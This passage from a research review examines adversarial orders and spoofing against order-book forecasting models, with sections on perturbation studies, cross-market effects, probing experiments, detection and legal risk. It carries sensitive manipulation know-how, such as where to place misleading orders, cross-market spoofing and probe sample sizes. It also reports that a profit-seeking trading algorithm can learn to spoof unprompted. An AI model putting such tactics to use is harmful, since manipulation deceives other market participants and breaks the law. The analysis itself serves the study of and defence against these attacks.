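Goldblum and colleagues did not test whether an adversary could profit from wrong forecasts. They attached no buying or selling rule to the forecasts, gave the adversary no order that it wanted filled, and reported no earnings. Nobody can trade at the size-weighted average, which can fall when somebody cancels a large sell order high in the book, even if every price at which a trader could buy or sell stays the same. A model owner whose trading rule checked forecasts against the mid-price might ignore many of those the attack produced.

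The adversary's cost of under a dollar also depends on the recording. In the precomputed attack, the adversary places orders at various moments of the minute and leaves them until they fill, so it would be exposed for much longer than the 0.6 seconds of the alleged spoofing episode described earlier. Other firms would see the orders and could respond during that time.

A model with 36% accuracy presumably makes many forecasts that are close to the line between two answers, so a small change in its input is enough to flip them. A model with a clearer signal might be harder to manipulate. Still, profitable models in this field are often only a little better than guessing, so it is reasonable to test weak predictors. Stronger predictors do exist on standard research data, though, and another group has attacked one of them with orders far smaller than these.

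### One-share orders against a stronger network

Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?*, tested DeepLOB, a well-known network that takes as input the prices and sizes of ten levels on each side of the book. They used ten days of data on five Helsinki-listed stocks. Their method adds small orders at empty prices between existing levels. If the sell orders rest at 10.02, 10.04 and 10.05, a single share offered at 10.03 becomes the new second level. Every level behind it moves back one place, and the old tenth level is no longer included in the network's input.

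The attacker places an order of the smallest allowed size at every empty price behind the best prices. These orders do not change the mid-price, so the correct answers stay the same. In the worked example, ten orders with a total size of ten pushed about half of the original levels out of the model's input.

| Model | Accuracy on original data | Gaps filled on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 49.3% |
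| Feed-forward | 61.1% | 51.0% |
| Recurrent | 70.4% | 57.9% |
| DeepLOB | 77.2% | 47.5% |

As in the work of Goldblum and colleagues, one of the best models on clean data had the largest drop in performance. Wu and colleagues chose the orders by a fixed rule, without optimization or knowledge of the model. In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021), they averaged five training runs and found a somewhat smaller drop, from 77.3% to 51.4%. The simpler models' performance did not drop when their input listed the size at every tick, including the empty ones, which suggests that the layout of the input caused the drop. DeepLOB applies the same small filter to successive levels, which makes sense only if neighbouring entries are always the same distance apart.

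This attack can cheaply make a forecast inaccurate, but it gives the adversary little control over what the model predicts instead. In the first experiment, DeepLOB classified almost every altered input as "flat". About 47% of the test cases really were flat, so always predicting "flat" would score almost the same as DeepLOB did. A flat forecast doesn't help an adversary who wants the model's owner to buy, but it might help one who wants to suppress a competitor's trading signals or leave a market maker without warning of a coming price move.

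The test also alters every snapshot in the input and does not simulate fills. A real adversary would need a book with gaps and would have to keep refilling them as the book changed. Gaps are most common where the tick is small relative to the price, which describes Nvidia better than Ford. Nvidia, the stock Goldblum and colleagues had the most difficulty with, may therefore be of the kind most exposed to this method.

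### Attacks through the price feed

Nehemya and colleagues, often cited alongside Goldblum and colleagues, study an adversary that alters prices on their way to the trader instead of placing orders. It either breaks into the data stream or controls the broker that supplies it.

Nehemya and colleagues' models take 25 minutes of a stock's opening, high, low and closing prices and forecast whether it will rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were 66% to 68% accurate on test sets with equal numbers of rises and falls. The researchers used 120 samples from three days in January 2018 to compute one fixed pattern of price changes for each stock and model. The changes averaged 0.02% of the price, which is under four cents for a $141 stock. Over the following six weeks, the patterns made the models forecast a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size moved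 the share of rise forecasts by no more than two percentage points.

The effect faded over the weeks and was weakest in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply. Patterns computed on one type of network also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% for IBM and Apple. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to shared preprocessing code. Their explanation fits the suspicion that surrogate attacks depend on the adversary and the victim computing similar features.

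A deep order cannot produce these changes, because an order resting at the fifth level leaves the opening, high, low and closing prices of trades unchanged. To reproduce the pattern on an exchange, the adversary would have to trade at the altered prices minute after minute, and every other participant would see those trades and could act on them. The study is evidence that trained predictors can be very sensitive to small, well-chosen changes, but it does not show how much of that sensitivity an adversary could exploit by placing orders.

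### Attacks in a market that reacts

Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, placed orders in a simulated market of 40 investors and one market maker, where the orders could change what happened next. The attack targeted the market maker, which followed a fixed rule instead of using a trained model. It raised both of its quotes when the book displayed more to buy than to sell, and lowered them in the opposite case.

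The adversary did not know this rule. It trained a surrogate model that forecast the next price move from twenty levels of the book with a precision of about 70%, and calculated which changes in size would most disturb that forecast. It then placed one-lot orders at the corresponding levels, where the average displayed size was mostly between 10 and 19 lots. It ignored changes that nobody can make with an order, such as lowering the price at the third level.

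Over 5,000 simulations, the market maker's average profit fell to 67% of what it had been without the adversary. With a trader who placed one-lot orders at random, it fell to 71%. The medians were 92% and 95%, respectively. Most of the harm came from having any such orders in the book, and the surrogate model added little. The adversary lost about 50,000 units of the simulation's currency on average, while the ordinary investors lost less than before. Miot writes that a profitable version would need more work.

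The design partly explains the weak result. The market maker responded only to which side of the book was larger, so an adversary who knew the rule would have put every order on one side. The surrogate instead led to a mix of buy and sell orders, whose effects on the total could cancel. A surrogate that forecasts prices fairly well can still be misleading about what the victim responds to.

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, combined a reactive market with trained victims. The victims were trading programs, including one from an industrial partner, that had learned by trial and error when to buy and sell. Their inputs contained the ten best prices and sizes on each side of the order book. The adversary was also a trained program, with the same starting budget. During training it had access to each of the victim's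 decisions and the profit that followed, which few real traders would have for a competitor.

The victims' returns fell by 64% to 95%, depending on the victim and the market settings. Only 10% to 18% of their losses came from trading directly with the adversary, which suggests that most of the damage came from the adversary's effect on the market. The adversary also lost money, between 14% and 43% of its budget, and it lost the most against the industrial program.

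Ataiefard and Hemmati compared each victim's results with and without the adversary but did not test a trader who placed random orders, and Miot's experiment shows how much that comparison can matter. They also did not report how far from the best price the adversary's orders rested, so ordinary trades that moved the price may have caused more of the damage than deep orders did.

Still, the adversary lost money in both simulations where the market responded to its orders, whereas in replayed data the cost was under a dollar. Neither simulation included a separate order that the adversary wanted filled, so they do not rule out a profit. But the losses suggest that the replayed figure is a poor guide to the cost of a real attempt.

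### Attacks since 2025

Nobody appears to have published an attack in 2025 or 2026 that uses chosen orders against a current order-book network. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included "order book" among the search terms for *When AI Meets Wall Street*, their survey of attacks on financial AI, but they describe in detail only one attack that uses chosen orders, from a 2021 study by Goldblum and colleagues.

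Recent attack research has focused on other problems. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025) alters stock price series and describes research on attacks against financial data as still at an early stage. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) feeds false posts to trading agents built on language models. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) compares the controls a firm might put on autonomous traders, including traders that manipulate the market, so it treats the model as a possible source of manipulation rather than its target.

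The shortage of new attacks is weak evidence that the newer networks are robust. Many of them still take as input the ten-level list of prices and sizes that failed in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Some designers train for robustness, but with random disturbances. *StochLOB* (2026) adds random corruption during training, including occasional very large shocks. It acknowledges that real stress in an order book has a direction and affects several levels together, and that random corruption is not guaranteed to cover such cases. A misleading order is also one-sided, and an adversary can tailor its level and size to the model.

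The recent work closest to an attack is by Fabre and Challet, who inserted hypothetical orders of different sizes and distances into their trained network's input and recorded how the forecast changed. They found that orders away from the best price can also have a short-term effect.

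## Measurements from real order data: does distance matter?

Fabre and Challet fitted their network to real orders, so its responses also estimate how prices move after orders at different distances. Other researchers have made similar estimates for stocks and currencies, and their results disagree. These estimates matter because the distance trade-off favors deep orders only if an order's influence falls more slowly with distance than its chance of being filled.

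### Coinbase and currency data: influence shrinks with distance

Fabre and Challet used the bitcoin and ether limit orders that reached Coinbase in the first week of December 2022, excluding those under $50 or more than 20% from the mid-price. They trained the network on a million orders and validated it on a million later ones, all from the first three days.

The network's inputs weight past orders by size, age and distance, using three decay rates for age and four for distance. Even at the slowest age rate, an order loses half its weight every 69 milliseconds. The distance rates vary far more, with an order losing half its weight within 0.07 basis points at the steepest rate and 693 at the flattest (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). Recent market orders and the spread bring the total to 31 inputs. A single layer of 64 units turns these into a range of likely mid-price moves over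 the next second. Since the flattest inputs hardly discount distant orders, the network could learn that they matter as much as near ones.

Fabre and Challet measured the model's response to their hypothetical orders as the change in the expected price move divided by its standard deviation, averaged over moments in the test data. The response grew with the order's size and shrank with its distance from the best price. It was largest for orders of $50,000 or more within a few basis points of the best price, although large orders to sell bitcoin still had a statistically significant effect 10 basis points away. With bitcoin near $17,000 that week, 10 basis points was about $17, or 1,700 of Coinbase's one-cent ticks. An order can therefore be many ticks from the best price but still close in percentage terms.

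The result for each combination of size and distance is an average over only ten moments, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The significance tests show only whether this one network responds consistently across those ten moments. A network trained on another week might respond differently.

Stenfors, Doraghi and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Market Spoofing*, found a similar decline in currency markets without using a neural network. They used order book snapshots taken every tenth of a second from October 2013 to February 2015 on EBS, a platform where banks and high-frequency firms trade currencies. The snapshots cover ten price levels on each side for euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen.

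Stenfors and colleagues searched for every episode in which the size at one price rose and then fell back to its starting value or below. The price had to stay behind the best price and within the ten visible levels throughout. They found about 45 million episodes, with a median duration of 0.2 seconds. Most are presumably ordinary trading, and the researchers do not count the episodes as spoofing. They then matched episodes with the nearest change at the best prices and checked whether that change would have been favourable to a spoofer. After an increase on the buy side, for example, a change is favourable if the best sell orders shrink or disappear while the best buy orders stay the same or grow. About 30% of the changes were favourable.

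For euro–dollar, the fitted formula is

log-odds of a favourable change = −0.764 + 0.100a + 0.073s.

Here s is the base-2 logarithm of the added size as a share of all the size on that side. The variable a represents the order's position and equals 1 if half of the size at the other prices on that side is ahead of the order, 2 if a quarter is, 3 if an eighth is, and so on. A typical episode has a 33% chance of a favourable change. The chance rises to 44% in an example from Stenfors and colleagues, where 20 million is added at the second level of a book with 130 million on that side and only 1 million at the best price.

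The formula can also be applied to the same 20 million placed further back. With a quarter of the other size ahead of it, the chance is 32%, and with half ahead it is 30%, which is less than for the typical small order. Most of the loss occurs near the front of the book, and moving from a quarter to a half lowers the chance by only two points. This resembles the flattening that Tran and colleagues found after the fourth level, but the logarithm builds this shape into the formula, so the currency data only weakly support it. Size and position together explain about 1% of the variation in outcomes, so they shift the odds over many attempts but barely help predict the outcome of any one.

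### Toronto and Nasdaq data: no clear decline over the first few levels

Tao and colleagues estimated how much each level of the book should count in the imbalance. They used data from ten Toronto stocks for the week of 5 June 2017. For each stock, they averaged the displayed sizes over short intervals and searched for the level weights that made the observed price changes most likely. The intervals were longer for slower stocks, so that prices varied by a similar number of ticks per interval. The weights reached three to five ticks deep.

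The pattern varied by stock, but overall the levels behind the best price had more weight than the best price itself. Tao and colleagues repeated the estimate for Bank of Montreal for each week of June, and for the first hour of trading in each month from June to September. The first-hour weights were steadier, and the deeper levels had more weight in all of these estimates.

Bank of Montreal is poorly suited to this check because its imbalance hardly predicts its price. Going from a balanced book to one with only buy orders raises the expected move by 0.10 ticks, while individual moves typically vary by about one tick. Because the relation is so weak, many different sets of weights will fit the data almost equally well. The estimates are more trustworthy for stocks such as BlackBerry, where the same change in the book raises the expected move by 0.47 ticks. Tao and colleagues estimated those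 from a single week of data.

*TradeGauntlet* contains a simpler comparison for five Nasdaq stocks on 21 June 2012. Once a second, it records the imbalance and the move in the mid-price over the following second, in half-spreads. The table shows the predicted move per unit of imbalance for the two stocks whose spread was usually one tick, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Stock | Imbalance at the best prices only | Imbalance over three levels |
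|---|---|---|
| Intel | 0.20 [0.17, 0.23] | 0.35 [0.29, 0.42] |
| Microsoft | 0.25 [0.22, 0.28] | 0.48 [0.41, 0.57] |

For the same imbalance, three levels predict nearly twice the price move that the best level does, but much of the difference may come from the units rather than from depth. The same order changes a three-level imbalance by less than a one-level imbalance because the difference between buy and sell shares is divided by a larger total. In the example book with 100 shares at every price, 100 extra shares to buy at the best price move the one-level imbalance from 0 to 0.33, while the same shares at any of the first three levels move the three-level imbalance only to 0.14. With Microsoft's slopes, the predicted price move is 0.084 half-spreads in the one-level model and 0.068 in the three-level model, so an order at the third level has slightly less effect per share in the three-level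 model than an order at the best price has in the one-level model.

That is still a large effect for an order two ticks from the front, but the regression cannot confirm it. The regression weights all three levels equally, so it assumes that distance makes no difference among them. Testing whether distance matters would require a separate slope for each level.

The other three stocks, Apple, Amazon and Google, had spreads of several ticks. Which stocks look vulnerable depends on whether the adversary must cover the spread or only needs to move a model's fair price by a tick. Imbalance over three levels predicted a move of at most 0.032 half-spreads for these three, which suggests that misleading orders would be useless there if the adversary must cover the spread. But a half-spread in these stocks is several times larger than in the other two, and in ticks the slopes of all five stocks lie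 between 0.13 and 0.24.

### Why the answers differ

| Source | Data | Measure of distance | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabre and Challet | Bitcoin and ether, 2022 | Basis points | Up to 20% from the mid-price | Response shrinks with distance |
| Stenfors and colleagues | Three currency pairs, 2013–2015 | Share of displayed size ahead of the order | Levels 2 to 10 | Favourable changes are likelier after orders nearer the front |
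| Tao and colleagues | Ten Toronto stocks, 2017 | Ticks | First 3 to 5 ticks | Weights do not fall with distance |
| *TradeGauntlet* | Five Nasdaq stocks, 2012 | Price levels | First 3 levels | Steeper slope with three levels for Intel and Microsoft, but no test of distance among them |

Part of the conflict disappears when the distances are all expressed in basis points. Agnico Eagle, a gold miner in the Toronto sample, traded at about 62 Canadian dollars in the spring of 2017, so four ticks were roughly 6 basis points. On Coinbase, orders at that distance could still have a noticeable effect. Weights that are flat over the first few ticks of a stock could still decline further out, beyond the range the Toronto estimates cover.

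The measurements also differ in what they count. Tao and colleagues relate prices to the size resting in the book, so an order that stays for ten seconds counts for all ten. In the inputs that Fabre and Challet chose, an order counts when it arrives, but less than 1% of its weight is left after half a second, and cancellations are not included. To hold that network's forecast up, a trader would have to keep submitting new orders, while leaving one order in place would be enough against a model that uses snapshots of the book. The Coinbase result is therefore the better guide to models that use the stream of messages, and the Toronto result to those that use the state of the book.

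Typical models use ten levels of the order book, but neither stock study measures how prices respond to the outer five. The currency data include those levels, though the median episode began at the third. A model owner who wants to know how much the eighth level matters in a particular stock would have to estimate it.

### Orders in one market and prices in another

A misleading order in one asset's book can also change the model's predicted price for another asset. Fabre and Challet trained a second network on the bitcoin and ether books together, with 62 inputs. Adding bitcoin orders moved the predicted ether price, and as before, the effect was stronger for large orders and weaker for distant ones. Adding ether orders had a weaker effect on the predicted bitcoin price, with no steady relation to size or distance. Fabre and Challet say this difference could be an accident of the data,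 but they think it more likely that ether is easier to spoof through bitcoin than bitcoin is through ether.

Stenfors and colleagues ran a comparable test on currencies. They estimated how an order's position in each of the three books relates to the next change at the best prices in each pair. The numbers below are the increase in the log-odds of a favourable change each time the displayed size ahead of the order halves.

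| Change in | Order in euro–dollar | Order in dollar–yen | Order in euro–yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro–dollar | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.002 |
| Dollar–yen | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.036 |
| Euro–yen | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.080 |

In each row, the pair's own book has the largest number, but in the euro–yen row the dollar–yen book comes close. Euro–yen is the thinnest of the three markets, with about 26 million displayed on each side, compared with more than 70 million in the others. As with bitcoin and ether, the thin market follows the deep ones more than it leads them. Stenfors and colleagues conclude that a manipulator could rest a genuine order in euro–yen and place the misleading one in either dollar pair.

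The misleading order would have to be larger in euro–dollar than in euro–yen, because its effect depends on its size relative to the book. One-tenth of one side of the book is about 8 million in euro–dollar and under 3 million in euro–yen. But the adversary would be harder to notice, because a model owner who monitors only the euro–yen book would see nothing unusual there, even if the model also reads the dollar pairs.

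The effects are small, however. A coefficient of 0.072 raises a 30% chance by about one and a half percentage points for each halving. Stenfors and colleagues also tested only the changes they could match in all three markets, about a tenth of the observations.

### Where suspected spoofers placed their orders

Traders who appear to have tried this provide another kind of evidence. In *Microstructure-based manipulation*, Lee, Eom and Park (2013) used complete order records from the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts. They found investors placing orders that were unlikely to be filled, to give the impression of a large imbalance. According to Fabre and Challet, the suspected orders were deep in the book. Tao and colleagues' summary of the results says that the practice was profitable and that the traders preferred volatile, low-priced shares in small companies with less transparent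 management.

The exchange's display rule helps explain why spoofing orders were placed so deep in the book. Until the end of 2001, the exchange published the size at each of the first five ticks on both sides, and the total size of all buy orders and all sell orders. An order beyond the fifth tick did not appear separately but still counted in full towards the total. That total works like an unweighted depth feature with no outer limit, which favors placing a misleading order as far from the best price as possible. To discourage spoofing, the exchange stopped publishing the totals in 2002 and increased the number of ticks it displayed from five to ten.

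Korean traders may have placed orders far from the best price because the published numbers did not account for distance. Their choice does not show that prices respond strongly to deep orders when other traders can see where those orders are. The evidence is also weaker because suspects were identified by searching for orders with little chance of being filled, which tends to find deep ones. Stenfors and colleagues note that earlier work by two of them suggested that spoof orders in liquid currency markets could be fairly small and close to the best price.

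*Strategic Spoofing Order Trading by Different Types of Investors* examines Taiwan's index futures and finds apparent spoofing by both individuals and institutions. The spoofing was profitable and more common when volume and volatility were high. Traders tended to place misleading sell orders when the price was high and misleading buy orders when it was low. Chen, Hsieh and Yang (2026) also study Taiwan's derivatives in *Order spoofing, price impact, and market quality*. *TradeGauntlet* cites their work in connection with price banding, an exchange rule that rejects orders at extreme prices.

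### Why a prediction is not an effect

Estimates from recorded data describe how prices moved after orders that many traders placed for many reasons. These estimates can differ greatly from the effect of an adversary's own order, which is what the adversary wants to know.

Suppose a large buy order appears at the fifth level on 100 occasions. In 90 of them, a fund is building up a position, and its later purchases raise the price by one tick. In the other ten, the trader has no further plans and the price doesn't move. A regression would attribute the average rise of 0.9 ticks to the order, even though the fund's later purchases caused it. If an adversary places an identical order and buys nothing afterwards, the price will not rise unless other traders react to it.

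The timing in Taiwan could mislead in a similar way. If traders place false sell orders when the price is unusually high, and unusually high prices tend to fall back anyway, a fall will follow many false orders that had no influence. In the currency data, shared news could also explain the result. The euro–yen price stays close to the euro–dollar price multiplied by the dollar–yen price, because otherwise traders could profit from the gap. News about the yen will therefore bring new orders in dollar–yen and move euro–yen even if nobody trading euro–yen looks at the dollar–yen book.

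The order of events is also uncertain. In half of the single-currency matches, Stenfors and colleagues measured the change at the best prices in the same snapshot as the peak in added size. A tenth of a second is long enough for the best price to change first and deeper orders to follow.

*TradeGauntlet* acknowledges the problem for its own regressions and warns that orders not meant to trade may move prices less than ordinary ones. The regressions do seem more likely to overstate the effect of misleading orders than to understate it, since these orders lack the real buying or selling that often accompanies genuine ones. The size of the error is unknown, and nothing suggests that it is the same at every distance. Deep orders from patient investors may carry different information from those of market makers near the front, so the predictive relation could be flat across distances even if the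 effect falls steeply, or the reverse.

The predictive relation is still useful for attacking a pricing model, because it is what the model learns. A linear model fitted to Microsoft's three-level imbalance would raise its forecast by 0.068 half-spreads after the 100-share order in the example book, regardless of who placed the order or why. If that is enough to make the model's owner buy, the adversary can sell to the owner even if the rest of the market doesn't move. An adversary who needs the market price to rise, as the one in the simulations by Cartea and colleagues partly did, depends on the order's causal effect. To estimate that effect, somebody would have to submit orders at random times, sizes and distances, and compare the price moves that follow with those at similar moments without an order.

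## Trading experiments: what an adversary can learn from its own orders

An adversary could run that experiment itself by placing probes, orders meant only to find out how a model or a market responds. The adversary learns very little from a single probe. Suppose it adds 500 shares to buy at 9.97 in the example book, and a second later the mid-price is half a cent higher. The order may have caused the rise, or a buyer may have happened to arrive. To tell the two apart, the adversary needs to record the price move in the second after each of many probes, and in a similar number of seconds when it placed nothing. It can then estimate the effect as the average price move after an order minus the average move without one.

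### How many probes an effect needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the price move over the chosen interval, which measures how much ordinary moves vary, and let e be the effect of the order. With n probes and n intervals without one, the estimate has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, e must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the adversary needs

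n = 2 × (2.8σ/e)², or about 16 × (σ/e)².

If ordinary moves are about as large as the effect, 16 probes are enough. If they are five times as large, it takes about 400, and if they are a hundred times as large, about 160,000.

The formula assumes that the intervals are independent and that the adversary chooses at random which of them get an order. Random timing makes outside news equally likely to arrive with and without a probe, so news adds noise to the estimate but does not bias it. Probing only when the adversary expects a rise can bias the estimate.

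Random timing does not help the adversary separate the reactions of several models that respond at once. If one firm's model raises its quotes after the probe and another firm's model sells into the rise, the mid-price may hardly move, and the adversary could conclude that neither model reacted. Ten weak reactions can also look like one strong one. Where the exchange keeps traders anonymous, the adversary sees only the combined effect of these reactions. This is enough for an adversary who wants the market price to rise, but not for one who needs a particular model's owner to buy.

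Probes can also interfere with each other. If a model uses the last minute of data, like those Goldblum and colleagues attacked, a cancelled order can still affect the result of the next probe, or of a comparison interval with no probe. Other traders may also notice the pattern and change their behavior during the experiment.

If the model's owner trades only when the forecast crosses a threshold, an order slightly too small to push it across will get no response, so a failure at one size does not rule out success at another. Testing five sizes at four distances means 20 combinations, each of which needs its own sample. Even if none of them works, on average one of the 20 will look effective by chance at the 5% significance level.

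### Displaying orders in a simulated market

*TradeGauntlet* includes an experiment of this kind in ABIDES, a simulator in which software agents trade through an exchange. The standard market has 1,116 agents. Some trade at random, some on an estimate of the asset's value, some follow trends and some make markets. The researchers did not program in a response to displayed orders, so prices move only through the agents' actions.

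The researchers first tried to measure profit. Their agent displayed orders one tick behind the best price, waited two seconds, traded a fifth of the size typically available at the best prices, and then cancelled the displayed orders. Over 100 sessions for each display size, the agent did 0.2 to 0.5 cents a share worse with the display than without it, but the results were too noisy to rule out a zero effect. The test could detect only gains of about 2 cents a share or more, ten to twenty times what the researchers expected from price responses fitted to Nasdaq data. The smallest detectable gain shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so detecting a gain of the expected size would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 sessions.

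Measuring the price response alone was much easier. Every 60 seconds, a probing agent placed six orders on one side of the book, switching sides each time. It recorded the mid-price after one, two and five seconds and cancelled the orders without making a trade of its own. Each session was matched with another that had the same random seed but none of these orders. The effect is the difference between the two sessions' price moves at the same moment, counted as positive if the price moved up after buy orders or down after sell orders. The researchers repeated the experiment in a thinner market with 20 value traders instead of 102.

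The table gives the effects in half-spreads, with 95% intervals in parentheses. Each row rests on 2,600 to 2,800 pairs.

| Market | Display size, relative to normal depth | Ticks behind best price | Effect after 1 second | Effect after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1× | 1 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60) |
| Standard | 2× | 1 | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.63) |
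| Standard | 6× | 1 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.53 (0.41 to 0.67) |
| Standard | 2× | 5 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.26) |
| Thin | 1× | 1 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.52) |
| Thin | 2× | 1 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.54) |
| Thin | 6× | 1 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.60) |
| Thin | 2× | 5 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.09) | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.39) |

Increasing the displayed size from one to six times normal depth tripled the change in imbalance but moved the price by the same amount. An adversary who assumed that the effect grows with size would waste most of its order. However, this result may not carry over to an attack on a fitted pricing model, because the simulated market has no agents of that type. A model that is linear in imbalance responds more to a larger order, regardless of how the simulated agents behave.

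In the standard market, moving the display from one tick to five ticks behind the best price removed nearly all of the one-second effect and about two-thirds of the five-second effect. But other agents also filled 5 to 9 lots of the near displays in each cycle (a lot is the simulator's unit of size), compared with fewer than one lot of the deep display. A buy order near the front absorbs sales that would otherwise have pushed the price down, so it can keep the price higher even if nobody has looked at it. The deep display is therefore the cleaner test of whether traders react to what they see. It had no measurable effect after one second but a clear one after five.

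In the thin market, the deep display's effect after five seconds was 0.23 half-spreads, compared with 0.36 for the near display of the same size. The intervals overlap so much that distance may have made little difference there. A model's owner should therefore not rely on the 0.01 figure as evidence that deep orders are harmless, especially in a thinly traded asset.

### An estimate of the sample a trader would need

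*TradeGauntlet* does not say how many probes a trader would need, but its intervals allow a rough estimate. An interval of 0.05 to 0.13 from about 2,700 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 1.06 half-spreads for the result of one pair. The same calculation for the other displays gives the following numbers, which are for the standard market and assume that cycles are independent.

| Display | Effect (half-spreads) | Pairs for an even chance of detection | Pairs for an 80% chance |
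|---|---|---|---|
| 1×, one tick back, after 1 second | 0.09 | 530 | 1,100 |
| 2×, one tick back, after 5 seconds | 0.49 | 210 | 420 |
| 2×, five ticks back, after 1 second | 0.01 | 24,000 | 50,000 |
| 2×, five ticks back, after 5 seconds | 0.16 | 950 | 1,900 |

The third row is especially uncertain because the true effect could be zero, in which case no number of probes would find it. Waiting five seconds instead of one cuts the sample needed to detect the deep display to a twenty-fifth, because the effect grows faster than the noise over the longer interval. A model that reacts within milliseconds could need a much shorter interval, which the experiment did not test.

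A trader in a real market has no twin session, so it must compare a minute with an order to another minute without one, and different news arrives in each. At one cycle a minute, 1,100 probes and 1,100 comparison minutes would take between five and six 6.5-hour trading days. The third row would take about a year, and the model's owner might well retrain the model in that time.

### What each probe costs and leaves behind

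The most informative probes are also the most likely to trade. At 5 to 9 lots a cycle, an adversary using 1,100 near displays would buy and sell a total of 5,500 to 9,900 lots it didn't want. Some of these trades would offset each other because the displays alternate sides, but the adversary would pay fees on all of them and often the spread when it closed a position. Deep displays avoid most of this cost but require more probes or a longer wait.

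The exchange records all of this. With six orders per display, 1,100 probes produce 6,600 submissions and nearly as many cancellations, at regular intervals and with few trades. *TradeGauntlet* gives some idea of how easily detectors catch varied order patterns. It generated 100 sessions with random order size, number, distance and timing, and ran three detectors on them, which flagged 64, 99 and 100 sessions. Those sessions also contained trades on the opposite side of the book, so they resemble a search for a working attack more than pure probing.

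The adversary never wants a probe to fill, so each one appears to meet the Dodd–Frank Act's definition of spoofing in futures markets. The adversary could face legal risk for a thousand misleading orders before it has earned anything.

### Learning from executed trades

A trader can also learn from the trades it completes. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) compares two ways of doing so in a simulated market. The study has no order book or resting orders, so it is relevant to how hard it is to learn a price response but does not directly address deep orders.

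The trader makes 21 trades and must start and finish with no shares. Each trade moves the price permanently, by an amount that grows with the trade's size to the power 0.1, so a ten-unit trade moves the price only 1.26 times as far as a one-unit trade. Many small purchases therefore push the price up further than one large sale pushes it down, and the trader can profit from the difference. A second, temporary cost grows with the square of the trade's size and keeps the best trades small.

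The first way to learn is to fit a model. The trader already knows the correct equations and estimates their three parameters from 500 or 5,000 sample orders, each split into equal trades. It then computes the most profitable round trip. The second way is reinforcement learning, in which a program without the equations tries out trades and adjusts its behavior to earn a higher reward. It gets 500 practice round trips.

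Tsaknaki and colleagues tested each result on 1,000 new round trips at three levels of volatility. The table gives the average profit in ten-thousandths of the simulation's currency unit. An asterisk marks a profit significantly above zero.

| Method | Low volatility | Middle volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer given the true parameters | 23* | 25 | 48 |
| Model fitted to 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
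| Model fitted to 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 round trips | 5* | 5* | 11 |

The fitted models have no significance asterisks because Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated the fitting 100 times and reported how often the result differed significantly from zero. With 5,000 orders, it did so in 36% of repetitions at low volatility. At middle volatility it did so in 5%, the rate that chance alone would produce.

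At middle volatility the reinforcement learner made a small profit, while the fitted model made about zero with ten times as much data. At low volatility the model fitted to 5,000 orders earned more than twice as much as the learner. The fitted model's weakness is that it turns estimation errors into large trades. At high volatility with 500 orders, its estimate of the temporary cost was 2 with a standard error of 17, when the true value was 3. A trader who believes that large trades cost almost nothing will make them, which presumably explains why the fitted model lost hundreds of times the possible gain. The learner never used such an estimate, and its results varied much less.

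Some of the program's success may come from how Tsaknaki and colleagues wrote its reward. The formula rewards buying, and the rules then force the program to sell everything in the last step. This favors steady purchases followed by one large sale, which happens to be profitable in this market. When they reversed the sign of the price term in the reward, the program sold first instead. The program learned to keep its trades small, but the direction came from the formula, so it is hard to say how much it discovered about the price response from 500 round trips.

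Only the high level of volatility is realistic. Tsaknaki and colleagues set it from Microsoft's price in April 2018 and made the ratio of volatility to price response match figures from real orders. The middle level is less than a fifth as high. At the high level, no method made a significant profit, and 1,000 attempts were not enough to show one even for the optimizer with perfect knowledge.

In this model, volatility does not change the expected profit of a fixed strategy, which is about 24 ten-thousandths based on the two calmer settings. At high volatility, the result of one round trip has a standard deviation of about 2,800 ten-thousandths. By a rough calculation, an adversary would then need about 50,000 round trips for an even chance of telling the profit from zero. The calibration assumes that each lasts 0.39 of a trading day, so completing them one after another would take roughly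 80 years.

### When an algorithm manipulates without instructions

A market maker may also run such experiments without meaning to manipulate anything, since letting an algorithm adjust its quotes in effect allows the algorithm to probe. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a November 2023 working paper by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, derives conditions under which such an algorithm learns to spoof. García Arenas's 2025 thesis includes a revised version.

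In the model, the algorithm takes as input its inventory and whether the sizes at the best prices are buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. At each step it can place a small or large limit order on either side, send a market order, or do nothing. Limit orders expire at the end of the step. The algorithm earns half the spread when a limit order fills and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of its inventory.

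Suppose the algorithm holds Cisco shares and the book is sell-heavy. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, a sell order at the best price had a 6.7% chance of filling within five seconds in a sell-heavy book and a 17.7% chance in a buy-heavy one. The algorithm can place a small sell order now and probably wait, or it can first place a large buy order, which is likely to make the book buy-heavy, and place its sell order in the next step, when it would have a much better chance of filling. An algorithm that maximizes long-run profit will place the buy order first if the better chance of selling outweighs the cost of holding the shares longer and perhaps buying more.

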